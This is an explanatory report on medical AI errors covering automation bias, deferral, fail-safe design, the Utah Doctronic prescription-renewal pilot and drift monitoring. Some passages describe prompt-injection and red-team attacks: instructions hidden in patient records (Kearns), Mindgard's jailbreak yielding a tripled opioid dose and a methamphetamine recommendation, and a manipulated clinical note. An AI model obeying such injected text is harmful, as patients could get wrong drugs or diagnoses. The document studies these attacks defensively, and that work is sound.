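Clinicians do not reliably catch these errors. In experiments, they often accept a wrong output when nothing marks it as doubtful, even on cases they would have got right alone. A warning can help, but it can also cause new mistakes.

When a system flags a case, the clinician knows they have to make the diagnosis themselves. If the system makes a mistake without flagging the case, the clinician has to notice it and then trust their own judgement over the model's.

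### Wrong suggestions that nobody flagged

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in software that supports clinical decisions.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from a simulated AI system, which the radiologists believed was a new product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

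| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have scored without suggestions, so part of the gap may be due to correct suggestions raising the scores in the first column. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

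*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and read them again six weeks later with the AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at these images slightly less actively when they had the AI, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, but that difference seems too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

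False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when they read it alone. Only two did so with the AI, even though it had marked three areas. It gave none of them a score above 35 out of 100, and the low scores may have reassured the readers. A false mark also gives readers a specific area to examine and dismiss, which a missed cancer does not.

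Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. That could exaggerate the effect, or it could hide some of it, because readers who see frequent mistakes have more reason to be suspicious. Other research suggests the effect isn't always so large. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

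### Faulty advice from a language model

A doctor can check the reasons a language model gives for its answer, but this doesn't always help. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Some received error-free suggestions, and the others received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians who received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although they had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and were free to ignore the advice.

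Developers often make a language model cite its sources so that doctors can verify its answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and shows the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer.

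With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA's citations made both good and bad advice more persuasive.

| Physician's decision | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
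| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues conclude that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer look verified. The physicians in this study had to read and rate every passage, but busy doctors may not open the sources.

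The most worrying figure is based on small numbers, and the researchers didn't control which wrong answers had convincing citations. Some of those answers may have been more plausible, so physicians might have accepted them even without a citation.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), harmful decisions among 225 physicians rose from 2% with aligned AI to 49% with adversarial AI.

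### A study in which physicians resisted

The best-known counter-evidence is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In this study, 153 primary care physicians tried to name skin diseases from photographs, with and without AI. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. In a separate, easier task, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and their accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when a language model explained a wrong prediction.

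Wrong AI advice did little additional harm in the study, but the physicians were already failing at the task without it. Their first diagnosis without AI was correct only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, about 380 in total. If their unaided accuracy was the same on those images, they would have got only about 44 of them right alone, so wrong advice had few correct diagnoses to change. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, therefore goes too far in reporting that clinicians caught the AI's errors. The result is also weak evidence about radiologists reading mammograms, who make many more correct diagnoses on their own.

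Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task, whether it was right or wrong. The timing of a language model's explanation also seemed to affect physicians. When it appeared before they had made their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed, since the order made no difference to the physicians' final accuracy. An independent first reading also can't expose every deception. Even without AI, radiologists usually diagnosed cancer when they read CT scans with artificial tumours.

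### What happens when the system says it is unsure

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians will read deferred cases exactly as they would without AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that assumption on 198 members of the public, who decided whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, and its own predictions were right on exactly half of them.

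The researchers varied whether participants learned that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they had neither piece of information. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they realised the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

Participants were less accurate when they saw the AI's prediction. When they saw only the prediction, a wrong one lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and a right one raised it by only 5.1. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, so a correct prediction could improve fewer answers. On this evidence, a system should tell users when it has deferred and hide its prediction. Bondi and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for other tasks or for experts.

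A later medical study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, followed that advice and ran into a different problem. It tested 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The AI gave a separate score for each disease. For one group, the system replaced the scores it classified as harmful with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows the clinicians' decisions on those diseases.

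| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The second row is the share of patients without the disease whom clinicians treated for it, and the third is the share of patients with the disease whom they left untreated. Replacing the scores with a deferral message removed the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments, so the message was as bad as a wrong score for patients who needed antibiotics. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

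When the AI gave no prediction for a disease, the clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that the message didn't mean that. If so, a sentence of explanation wasn't enough. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. In Bondi's experiment, participants had only one question to answer, so there was no other AI answer for them to turn to.

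After the AI deferred, clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed treatments 2 percentage points more often than they did without AI, compared with 13 points for those who hadn't used it. Practice may therefore help, although the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

### Warnings that leave the advice visible

Another option is to show the advice with a warning about how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. In half of the trial, physicians had only the advice. In the other half, they also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in general tests, along with an accuracy rating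 and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is probably the most encouraging result for flagged errors, because the warning pointed to particular cases and the physicians still had to work out what was wrong. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure. The method would fail if the other three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, because the light would then be green.

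### Too many flags and too little practice

Warnings lose value when most are false, because people tend to ignore or rush through alarms after too many false ones. This is called alarm fatigue. In the earlier detector example, about nine in ten flags were false alarms, even at the strict setting. A clinician who has just dismissed 20 flagged images as ordinary has good reason to expect the next to be ordinary too.

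The study of respiratory failure didn't test this. About 89% of the predictions it withheld were wrong, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which ones to withhold. In the brain tumour study described earlier, a little over a third of the withheld predictions were wrong. Clinicians might take a system's deferrals less seriously when fewer of the withheld predictions are wrong.

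There is little direct evidence on how clinicians respond to months of false AI flags, but the mammogram study gives some idea of how much time flags take. Readers typically spent 25 seconds on a case without AI marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more. At that rate, 200 mammograms with four or more marks each would take half an hour longer to read than 200 without marks. Deferred cases also take time, and the next section discusses who is available to read them.

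Clinicians could also lose or never develop the skills they need to catch errors. The least experienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did in the study by Xu and colleagues. A trainee who always sees the AI's answer first gets less practice at diagnosing alone, the skill that seems to protect experienced doctors.

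*Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may stop generating their own lists of possible diagnoses if they use a language model just to get answers. The concern is reasonable, but it draws largely on opinion pieces and surveys, which don't measure how much skill doctors lose.

### The legal reason to agree with the AI

A doctor may also go along with the AI because disagreeing looks legally dangerous. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. People acting as jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The researchers varied only what they told the jurors about AI. The table combines Bettelheim's figures with those in Brown University's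 *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What the jurors learned | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The AI had found the bleed | 72.9% |
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed | About 50% |

In a second case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer. When the AI had found the cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient. Fewer jurors in the experiment ruled against the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

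This gives doctors a reason to accept the AI's false alarms. A radiologist who thinks an AI's mark is a harmless shadow takes a legal risk by dismissing it, but very little by ordering another scan. Bernstein calls the likely result "defensive medicine", with extra tests that cost money and worry patients. When the AI misses something, a radiologist who also misses it is, if anything, slightly better protected than one who had no AI, so the threat of a lawsuit gives radiologists no extra reason to search a scan that the AI has cleared.

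The jurors were ordinary people responding to a written case, and courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice. Still, doctors can act on fear of being sued before courts rule. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

Reading a scan twice may reduce the radiologist's legal risk. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment with 282 participants, which used a similar missed brain bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, than against one who had read it twice. If one of the two readings comes before the AI's answer, the radiologist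 also has an independent opinion to compare with it. But reading every scan twice takes time, which hospitals often buy AI to save.

### How many errors remain

Suppose a model makes 300 errors in a year and the system flags 60% of them. Clinicians catch 90% of the flagged errors and 40% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Errors that clinicians catch | 162 | 48 | 210 |
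| Errors that remain | 18 | 72 | 90 |

Four in five of the remaining errors were never flagged. Even if clinicians caught every flagged error, 72 would still get through.

The 40% rate has the most evidence behind it. It is close to the 39% sensitivity in the study by Taib and colleagues and within the 20% to 46% range in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. The counts from Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions and that physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of them (34%). All these figures come from tests with many errors, not from routine work.

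The 60% figure depends on the kind of error. In the brain tumour study, withholding the least certain 5% of answers caught about half of the errors, but detectors do much worse on diseases the model wasn't trained on.

The 90% rate has the least support. In the study of respiratory failure, clinicians made the right treatment decision only 55% of the time after the AI deferred. Those decisions were difficult, and clinicians got only 62% right without AI, so they might well reach 90% on an easier task. But at 55%, 81 flagged errors would remain instead of 18, and the total would rise from 90 to 153.

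The three rates also affect one another, because cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people. In the wildlife experiment, participants who didn't see the AI's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs it classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong. In the skin disease study, before seeing CORA's answer, physicians were right in 73% of the decisions where CORA was right and 52% of those where it was wrong. A hospital that measures its doctors' accuracy on ordinary cases will therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors they catch.

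Improving the detector can also lower the share of unflagged errors that clinicians catch. Suppose the 120 unflagged errors consist of 60 obvious ones, of which clinicians catch 70%, and 60 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. The average is 40%, as before. A better detector then also flags the 60 obvious errors, which raises the share of errors flagged from 60% to 80%. The 60 errors still unflagged are all subtle, so clinicians miss 54 of them, along with 24 of the 240 flagged ones. The total missed falls from 90 to 78. It would have fallen to 60 if clinicians still caught 40% of the unflagged errors.

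This calculation holds only if clinicians stay as alert as they were without the detector. If they come to trust it and look less carefully at cases without a flag, more errors will remain. A hospital therefore can't predict its remaining errors by multiplying rates from separate studies. It has to test the model, the detector and its own clinicians together, on cases with known answers.

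## What does a design that fails safe look like?

A design fails safe if, when the software gives a wrong answer or none, the patient is no worse off than under ordinary care. Engineers can design a train's brakes to come on when the brake line breaks, because a stopped train is usually safe. Medicine has no single state that is safe for every patient, because someone with a collapsed lung gets worse without treatment. The safe state therefore depends on what the software is used for.

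### Choosing the safe state

Software used as a second reader fails safely by showing no output and leaving the radiologist to read the image as usual. The radiologist still has to know that the software didn't analyse the image, or they may take an empty screen to mean that it found nothing. Clinicians in the study of respiratory failure may have made this mistake when the system withheld one score and showed the others. Hiding all the output for a case is probably safer than hiding part of it.

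If a worklist filter returns no result for a scan it can't read, an urgent scan can be left at the back of the queue. Suppose the unreadable scan is tenth in line and each scan takes five minutes. The patient would wait 45 minutes. If the software moves eight suspicious scans from further back to the front, the wait becomes 85 minutes, and it grows with every new suspicious scan. The software can prevent this by keeping the unreadable scan in tenth place and moving scans it has scored as normal behind it. If the doctor's request mentions something urgent, such as sudden breathlessness, the scan should move to the front. A filter that removes normal scans from the list must never remove one it couldn't read.

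An autonomous system fails safe by referring the patient, but the referral works only if somebody books the appointment and the patient can get to it.

### The layers, in order

A fail-safe design puts several checks and limits around the model:

1. The software checks the file and the picture. It confirms that the image arrived intact, verifies any digital signature, and rejects blurred images and body parts the developer never tested.
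2. A detector checks whether the image is unfamiliar, though it may well miss an unlisted disease.
3. The model runs, but its output stays hidden for now.
4. The software compares the model's confidence with the hospital's thresholds.
5. Ordinary software outside the model limits what the output can do. For example, a worklist tool may reorder scans but not delete them, and a note summariser can't prescribe.
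6. If a check fails, the system hands the case to a particular person or team with a reason, such as "not analysed, image too dark".
7. The system logs the input, the software version, the result of each check and what the clinician did.
8. Staff can shut the system down at any time, and they have practised working without it.

A check that crashes or times out should count as failed. Otherwise, a damaged file that stops the detector from working could go straight to the model.

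The reason given at handover determines who can help. A radiographer can retake a dark image in minutes if the patient is still in the room, but only a radiologist can interpret a strange one. The handover should leave out the model's guess because it can mislead the reader.

Several checks together protect less than their individual miss rates suggest if the same case can get past all of them. If three checks each missed 10% of bad cases independently, only one bad case in 1,000 would get past all three. But the lung tumour that the earlier chest classifier confidently labelled pneumonia could pass every check, because the file is valid and the image looks like an ordinary chest radiograph. Only the limit on the system's permitted actions would then protect the patient.

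The table applies this to two imaginary tools, one that reorders a chest X-ray worklist and one that summarises a patient's notes.

| Tool | Failure | How it shows | Safe state | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worklist | Knee image labelled "chest" | Picture check rejects it | Scan keeps its place, with no score | Radiographer corrects the label |
| Worklist | Unlisted disease scored as normal | Usually nothing | Every scan stays on the list | Radiologist reads it in turn |
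| Worklist | New scanner software shifts the scores | Sudden jump in flags | Order of arrival, urgent requests first | Head of department and supplier |
| Summary | A letter fails to load | Software finds no text | No summary, and a notice naming the letter | Doctor reads the originals |
| Summary | The model leaves out an allergy | Usually nothing | Allergy list copied directly from the record | Doctor checks the list |
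| Summary | Hidden instruction to order a drug | Log records a blocked action | No order and no summary | Doctor reads the notes, security staff investigate |

When a failure usually gives no visible sign, no alarm can trigger the safe state, so the safe state has to be in place all the time. For example, the allergy list must appear next to every summary, including the good ones.

### What limits on actions can and can't stop

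*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) measured how much a safer design protects an application that writes medical reports. In the original version, one language model had access to every tool. In the redesign, several models each did one part of the job, and a fixed list set which tools each could use. Kearns attacked both versions with five language models, hiding instructions in synthetic patient records and in notes attached to reference X-rays.

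Attacks aimed at something other than the report's content, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool, succeeded in 21.7% of trials with the original design and 2.5% with the redesign. The redesign stopped seven attacks that had made the original misuse a tool. In six of them, the model still tried to carry out the attacker's instruction and the list blocked it, so the protection didn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

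But text written to change the reported diagnosis, placed in a patient's record, succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with the original design and 22 of 30 with the redesign. The tool is meant to write diagnoses, so a false one breaks no rule. A doctor can catch it only by checking something that hasn't passed through the language model, such as the original test result.

Kearns grouped the attacks by aim after running them and tested the redesign as a whole, so the results don't show how much each limit contributed. Unlike the earlier assistant with four defences, the safer version was also more useful, with 86.5% of its reports accurate, compared with 72.5% before.

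### A system that can refuse a photograph

The FDA authorised LumineticsCore, the autonomous system that screens for diabetic eye disease, in 2018 under the name IDx-DR. It can report more than mild disease and refer the patient to an eye specialist, report no more than mild disease and advise another test in 12 months, or return "insufficient quality". In the last case, staff can retake the photographs, widen the pupils with eye drops and try again, or refer the patient.

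In the trial that supported the authorisation, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), the system gave a result for 96% of patients and detected 87% of the cases of more than mild disease among them. The other 13% of cases got a negative result from photographs of acceptable quality, so the system's option to refuse an image didn't help them. The repeat test a year later limits the harm if the disease progresses slowly.

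Refusals can be far more common outside a trial. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 clinics in Thailand that were using or preparing to use Google's system for the same disease. Nurses often had to take photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, and the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost pay. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared needless referrals.

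This wasn't a safe state by the definition used here. Before the clinics used the AI, they sent their photographs to a specialist, who could often judge an imperfect one. The patient might wait weeks for the result but didn't have to travel. The researchers later changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed rejected images before anyone referred the patient. A developer who tests only the AI's accuracy on accepted images would miss this problem, because a stricter quality threshold usually raises that figure.

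### Taking the history but leaving the advice to a doctor

A conversational system can fail more safely if it never gives the final advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot that works this way. It asks about the patient's symptoms and history but withholds any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It then drafts a summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, which a physician can edit before the patient receives anything.

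In 60 simulated text consultations with actors as patients, the AI took better histories and wrote better drafts than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who had to follow the same rules. Those clinicians weren't used to withholding advice, so the comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is.

This design protects against bad advice in the conversation, but the physician still relies on a history that the model collected and summarised. If the model never asks about chest pain, the physician may not notice that the answer is missing. The patient also has to wait for the review, so the system needs a separate, immediate route to emergency care.

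### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot with the telehealth company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, this was the first time an AI system could legally take part in routine renewals in the United States.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits Doctronic's AI to renewing 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances such as opioids. Patients prove their identity and photograph their prescription label, and the software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness.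 It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician's review. The system logs every decision, and either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time.

Physician review becomes lighter over three phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Public accounts of these phases differ. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each category of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, whereas the agreement requires a physician to check all of them.

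One of the pilot's safe states looks weak. If the software can't read the label or match it to the patient, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives them an email address for technical support. A patient about to run out of a blood pressure drug needs someone who can supply it. Sending the patient to their pharmacy seems like a better fallback, since a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill, such as a 30-day supply, of a non-controlled drug that the patient already takes and the pharmacy has on file. The software could also send the patient directly to one of the company's physicians.

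The system may also lack information that a patient's own doctor would have. In a memorandum published in May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says that Surescripts records which drugs a patient has collected, but doesn't reliably show recent test results or whether a doctor has stopped a drug. The office concedes that this matters most for long-term conditions, the kind the pilot treats. It says that the pilot's drug list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes requiring up-to-date test results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The original list was therefore riskier than the office's description suggests.

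The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and sending patients who take any of the three clot-preventing drugs to a physician if they report any sign of bleeding. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that one drug was removed but does not name it.

#### What the outside testers found

In January, researchers at the security company Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to claim that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended, to triple the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin and to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. Mindgard told Axios that it contacted Doctronic on 23 January and got an automated reply two days later saying the problem was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say the flaws remained, and Doctronic's support system closed that request too.

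Doctronic's leaders replied that Mindgard had tested a different system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says the Utah version reads the patient's drugs from their records, checks doses against outside databases and refers unusual behaviour to a physician. He argues that a chatbot that produces unsafe text may still be unable to authorise a prescription. Mindgard's founder said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

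The state largely agreed with Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public update from about three months into the pilot, concludes that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users" and reports no serious safety incidents. But typical users don't try to deceive the system, so their safety is weak evidence of how it handles an attack.

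Pavelle's main point is still good. If ordinary software blocks every drug outside the list and every dose change, the OxyContin result can't become a prescription in Utah, whatever the chatbot writes. The same kind of protection worked in Kearns's experiment.

#### Could a manipulated note reach the physician?

SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn* reports that researchers testing the public service got a tripled dose into a clinical note, which the system apparently could have passed to a human clinician for approval. No published test shows whether the same could happen in the Utah pilot.

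The pilot's limits would stop a false dose but not necessarily a false history. Suppose a patient taking a clot-preventing drug reports unusual bruising, but the AI's note records no bleeding. The drug is on the list, the dose matches the database and the prescription is genuine, so those checks pass and the physician sees a routine request. Patients can lie to human doctors too, so the new danger is mainly that the AI's note may differ from what the patient wrote. Showing the physician the patient's answers and the database entry beside the note would make a discrepancy easier to spot, though a busy physician may not compare them.

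The physician's review was also the state's main defence of the pilot. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement late. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the members argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal, but this argument applies only to phase one.

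#### The first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% to physicians, who found 31% of these handovers overly cautious.

For every 1,000 requests, this means 720 recommended renewals, and the first physician would want more information on about 65 of them. Fierce Healthcare reports a higher agreement rate of 97%, counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it. At that rate, about 22 of the 720 renewals would satisfy neither physician. In phase three, most of those would reach the pharmacy without anyone checking them.

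These figures are uncertain because the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question it failed to ask. The state has started an independent evaluation.

Of the 280 cases passed to a physician, about 87 would be needless. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more of them, and it hopes to add more drugs. Either change would save patients time but weaken the limits the safety argument depends on. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of this "scope creep", in which a tool changes after approval without the same scrutiny. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, but ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

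### When there are too many cases to hand over

Every design described here needs a clinician with time to take the deferred cases. Suppose a hospital's software handles 400 chest studies a day and clears the normal ones without a radiologist. The quality check rejects 12, the detector flags 20 and the confidence check withholds another 20, so the system defers 52. If the radiologists have time for only 40 extra readings a day, the backlog grows by 12 studies a day and reaches 60 after five days.

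If the hospital adjusted the thresholds so that the system deferred 40 cases a day on average, the number would still exceed 40 on nearly half of all days, because it varies by chance. If each study had the same independent chance of deferral, the average would have to be about 29 to keep the daily total within 40 on roughly 39 days out of 40. Lowering the average from 52 to 29 would require the system to answer 23 more doubtful cases a day. If that is too risky, the hospital needs to add radiologist time or let the software clear fewer kinds of study.

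Then the scanner's manufacturer installs an update, and the system immediately starts flagging and deferring 60% of studies, or 240 a day. Only 40 of these can be read each day, so after five days 1,000 patients are waiting.

Chance alone would almost never produce such a jump. Flags come in bursts because a single cause, such as a scanner, a software version, a badly set exposure or an outbreak of a new disease, can affect many images. Suppose the detector's scores follow a bell curve and it normally flags the highest 13%. If an update raises every score by 1.4 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 60%. The images may look almost the same to a radiologist, and the model may still read most of them correctly.

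The worst response would be to let the software defer only the 40 most doubtful cases each day. The queue would look normal, but the software's answers for the other 200 flagged patients would also look ordinary, just when the hospital had most reason to distrust them.

A better design treats a burst of flags as a single failure of the whole system. For example, if the number of flags passes 80 in a day, the software stops clearing studies and alerts the head of department. Radiologists go back to reading in order of arrival, with urgent requests first. Meanwhile, the hospital can ask the manufacturer to reverse the update, or check the model on a sample of new images that radiologists have already read.

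Returning to ordinary care requires enough radiologists to read every study. At five minutes each, 400 studies a day take about 33 hours to read, and spare capacity for 40 readings covers less than three and a half of those hours. A hospital that has cut its radiology staff because the software clears most studies can still switch the software off, but it no longer has enough people to do the reading. It needs an agreement with another hospital or a remote reading service before the first burst arrives.

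## How are failures noticed after deployment, and what do regulators ask for?

A hospital can often tell that its patients or images have changed by comparing recent cases with earlier ones. The hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to find out whether the model now makes more mistakes, and these may arrive months later. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom expect manufacturers to monitor their products and manage the risks, but their general rules don't require any particular safeguard, such as an out-of-distribution detector.

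### Why checking one image at a time misses slow change

An OOD detector checks each image separately, so it can miss a change in the mix of ordinary images. Suppose a developer tests a retinal model on equal numbers of sharp, average and slightly blurred photographs. The model is right on 95%, 90% and 80% of them respectively, or about 88% overall. If a clinic's old camera makes all its photographs slightly blurred, the model's accuracy there falls to 80%. The detector would probably not flag any of these photographs, because each one resembles some that the developer tested.

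Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, call this a subgroup shift. They trained a model to grade diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs from California. Its sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. The lowest figure is imprecise because it comes from Native American patients, who supplied only about 1% of the test images. The researchers also acknowledge that the model was too insensitive for real use. Still, with differences like these, a clinic's error rate can depend on who its patients are, even if no single image looks unusual.

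### Comparing one batch with another

Monitoring software therefore compares batches of cases. It can compare inputs, such as the patients' ages or the features a network extracts from their images, or outputs, such as the share of images the model flags. Both are available on the day of the scan. Accuracy is the most informative measure, but it can't be measured until the diagnoses are known.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a metric over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Suppose a model reads 400 chest radiographs a day and normally flags 40 of them (10%). Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 6, so limits three standard deviations either side of 40 would be 22 and 58. A jump to 100 flags would cross the upper limit on the first day.

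If the rate rises to 46 flagged images a day, each day has only about one chance in 40 of crossing the limit. Over 25 days, however, the model would flag about 1,150 images instead of the expected 1,000, an excess of about five standard deviations. Hospitals should therefore monitor both daily counts and totals over longer periods.

A two-sample test checks whether two batches could plausibly have come from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this with the model's scores. For each possible cut-off s, the software calculates the share of old scores at or below s, F_old(s), and the same share for the new scores, F_new(s). The test uses the largest gap between them:

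D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

| Cut-off | Old scores at or below it | New scores at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 48% | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 78% | 64% | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 79% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 91% | 0.04 |

If no other cut-off gives a larger gap, D is 0.14. With 500 scores in each batch, chance produces a D above about 0.086 only 5% of the time, so the software raises an alarm. With 100 scores in each batch, that threshold rises to about 0.19, so a gap of 0.14 could easily be due to chance.

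A hospital that ran the test every week at the 5% level would get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. If the software tests each of a model's 14 findings separately, it needs a stricter limit, about 0.11 for batches of 500, to keep the overall false alarm rate near 5%.

### Does accuracy reveal drift?

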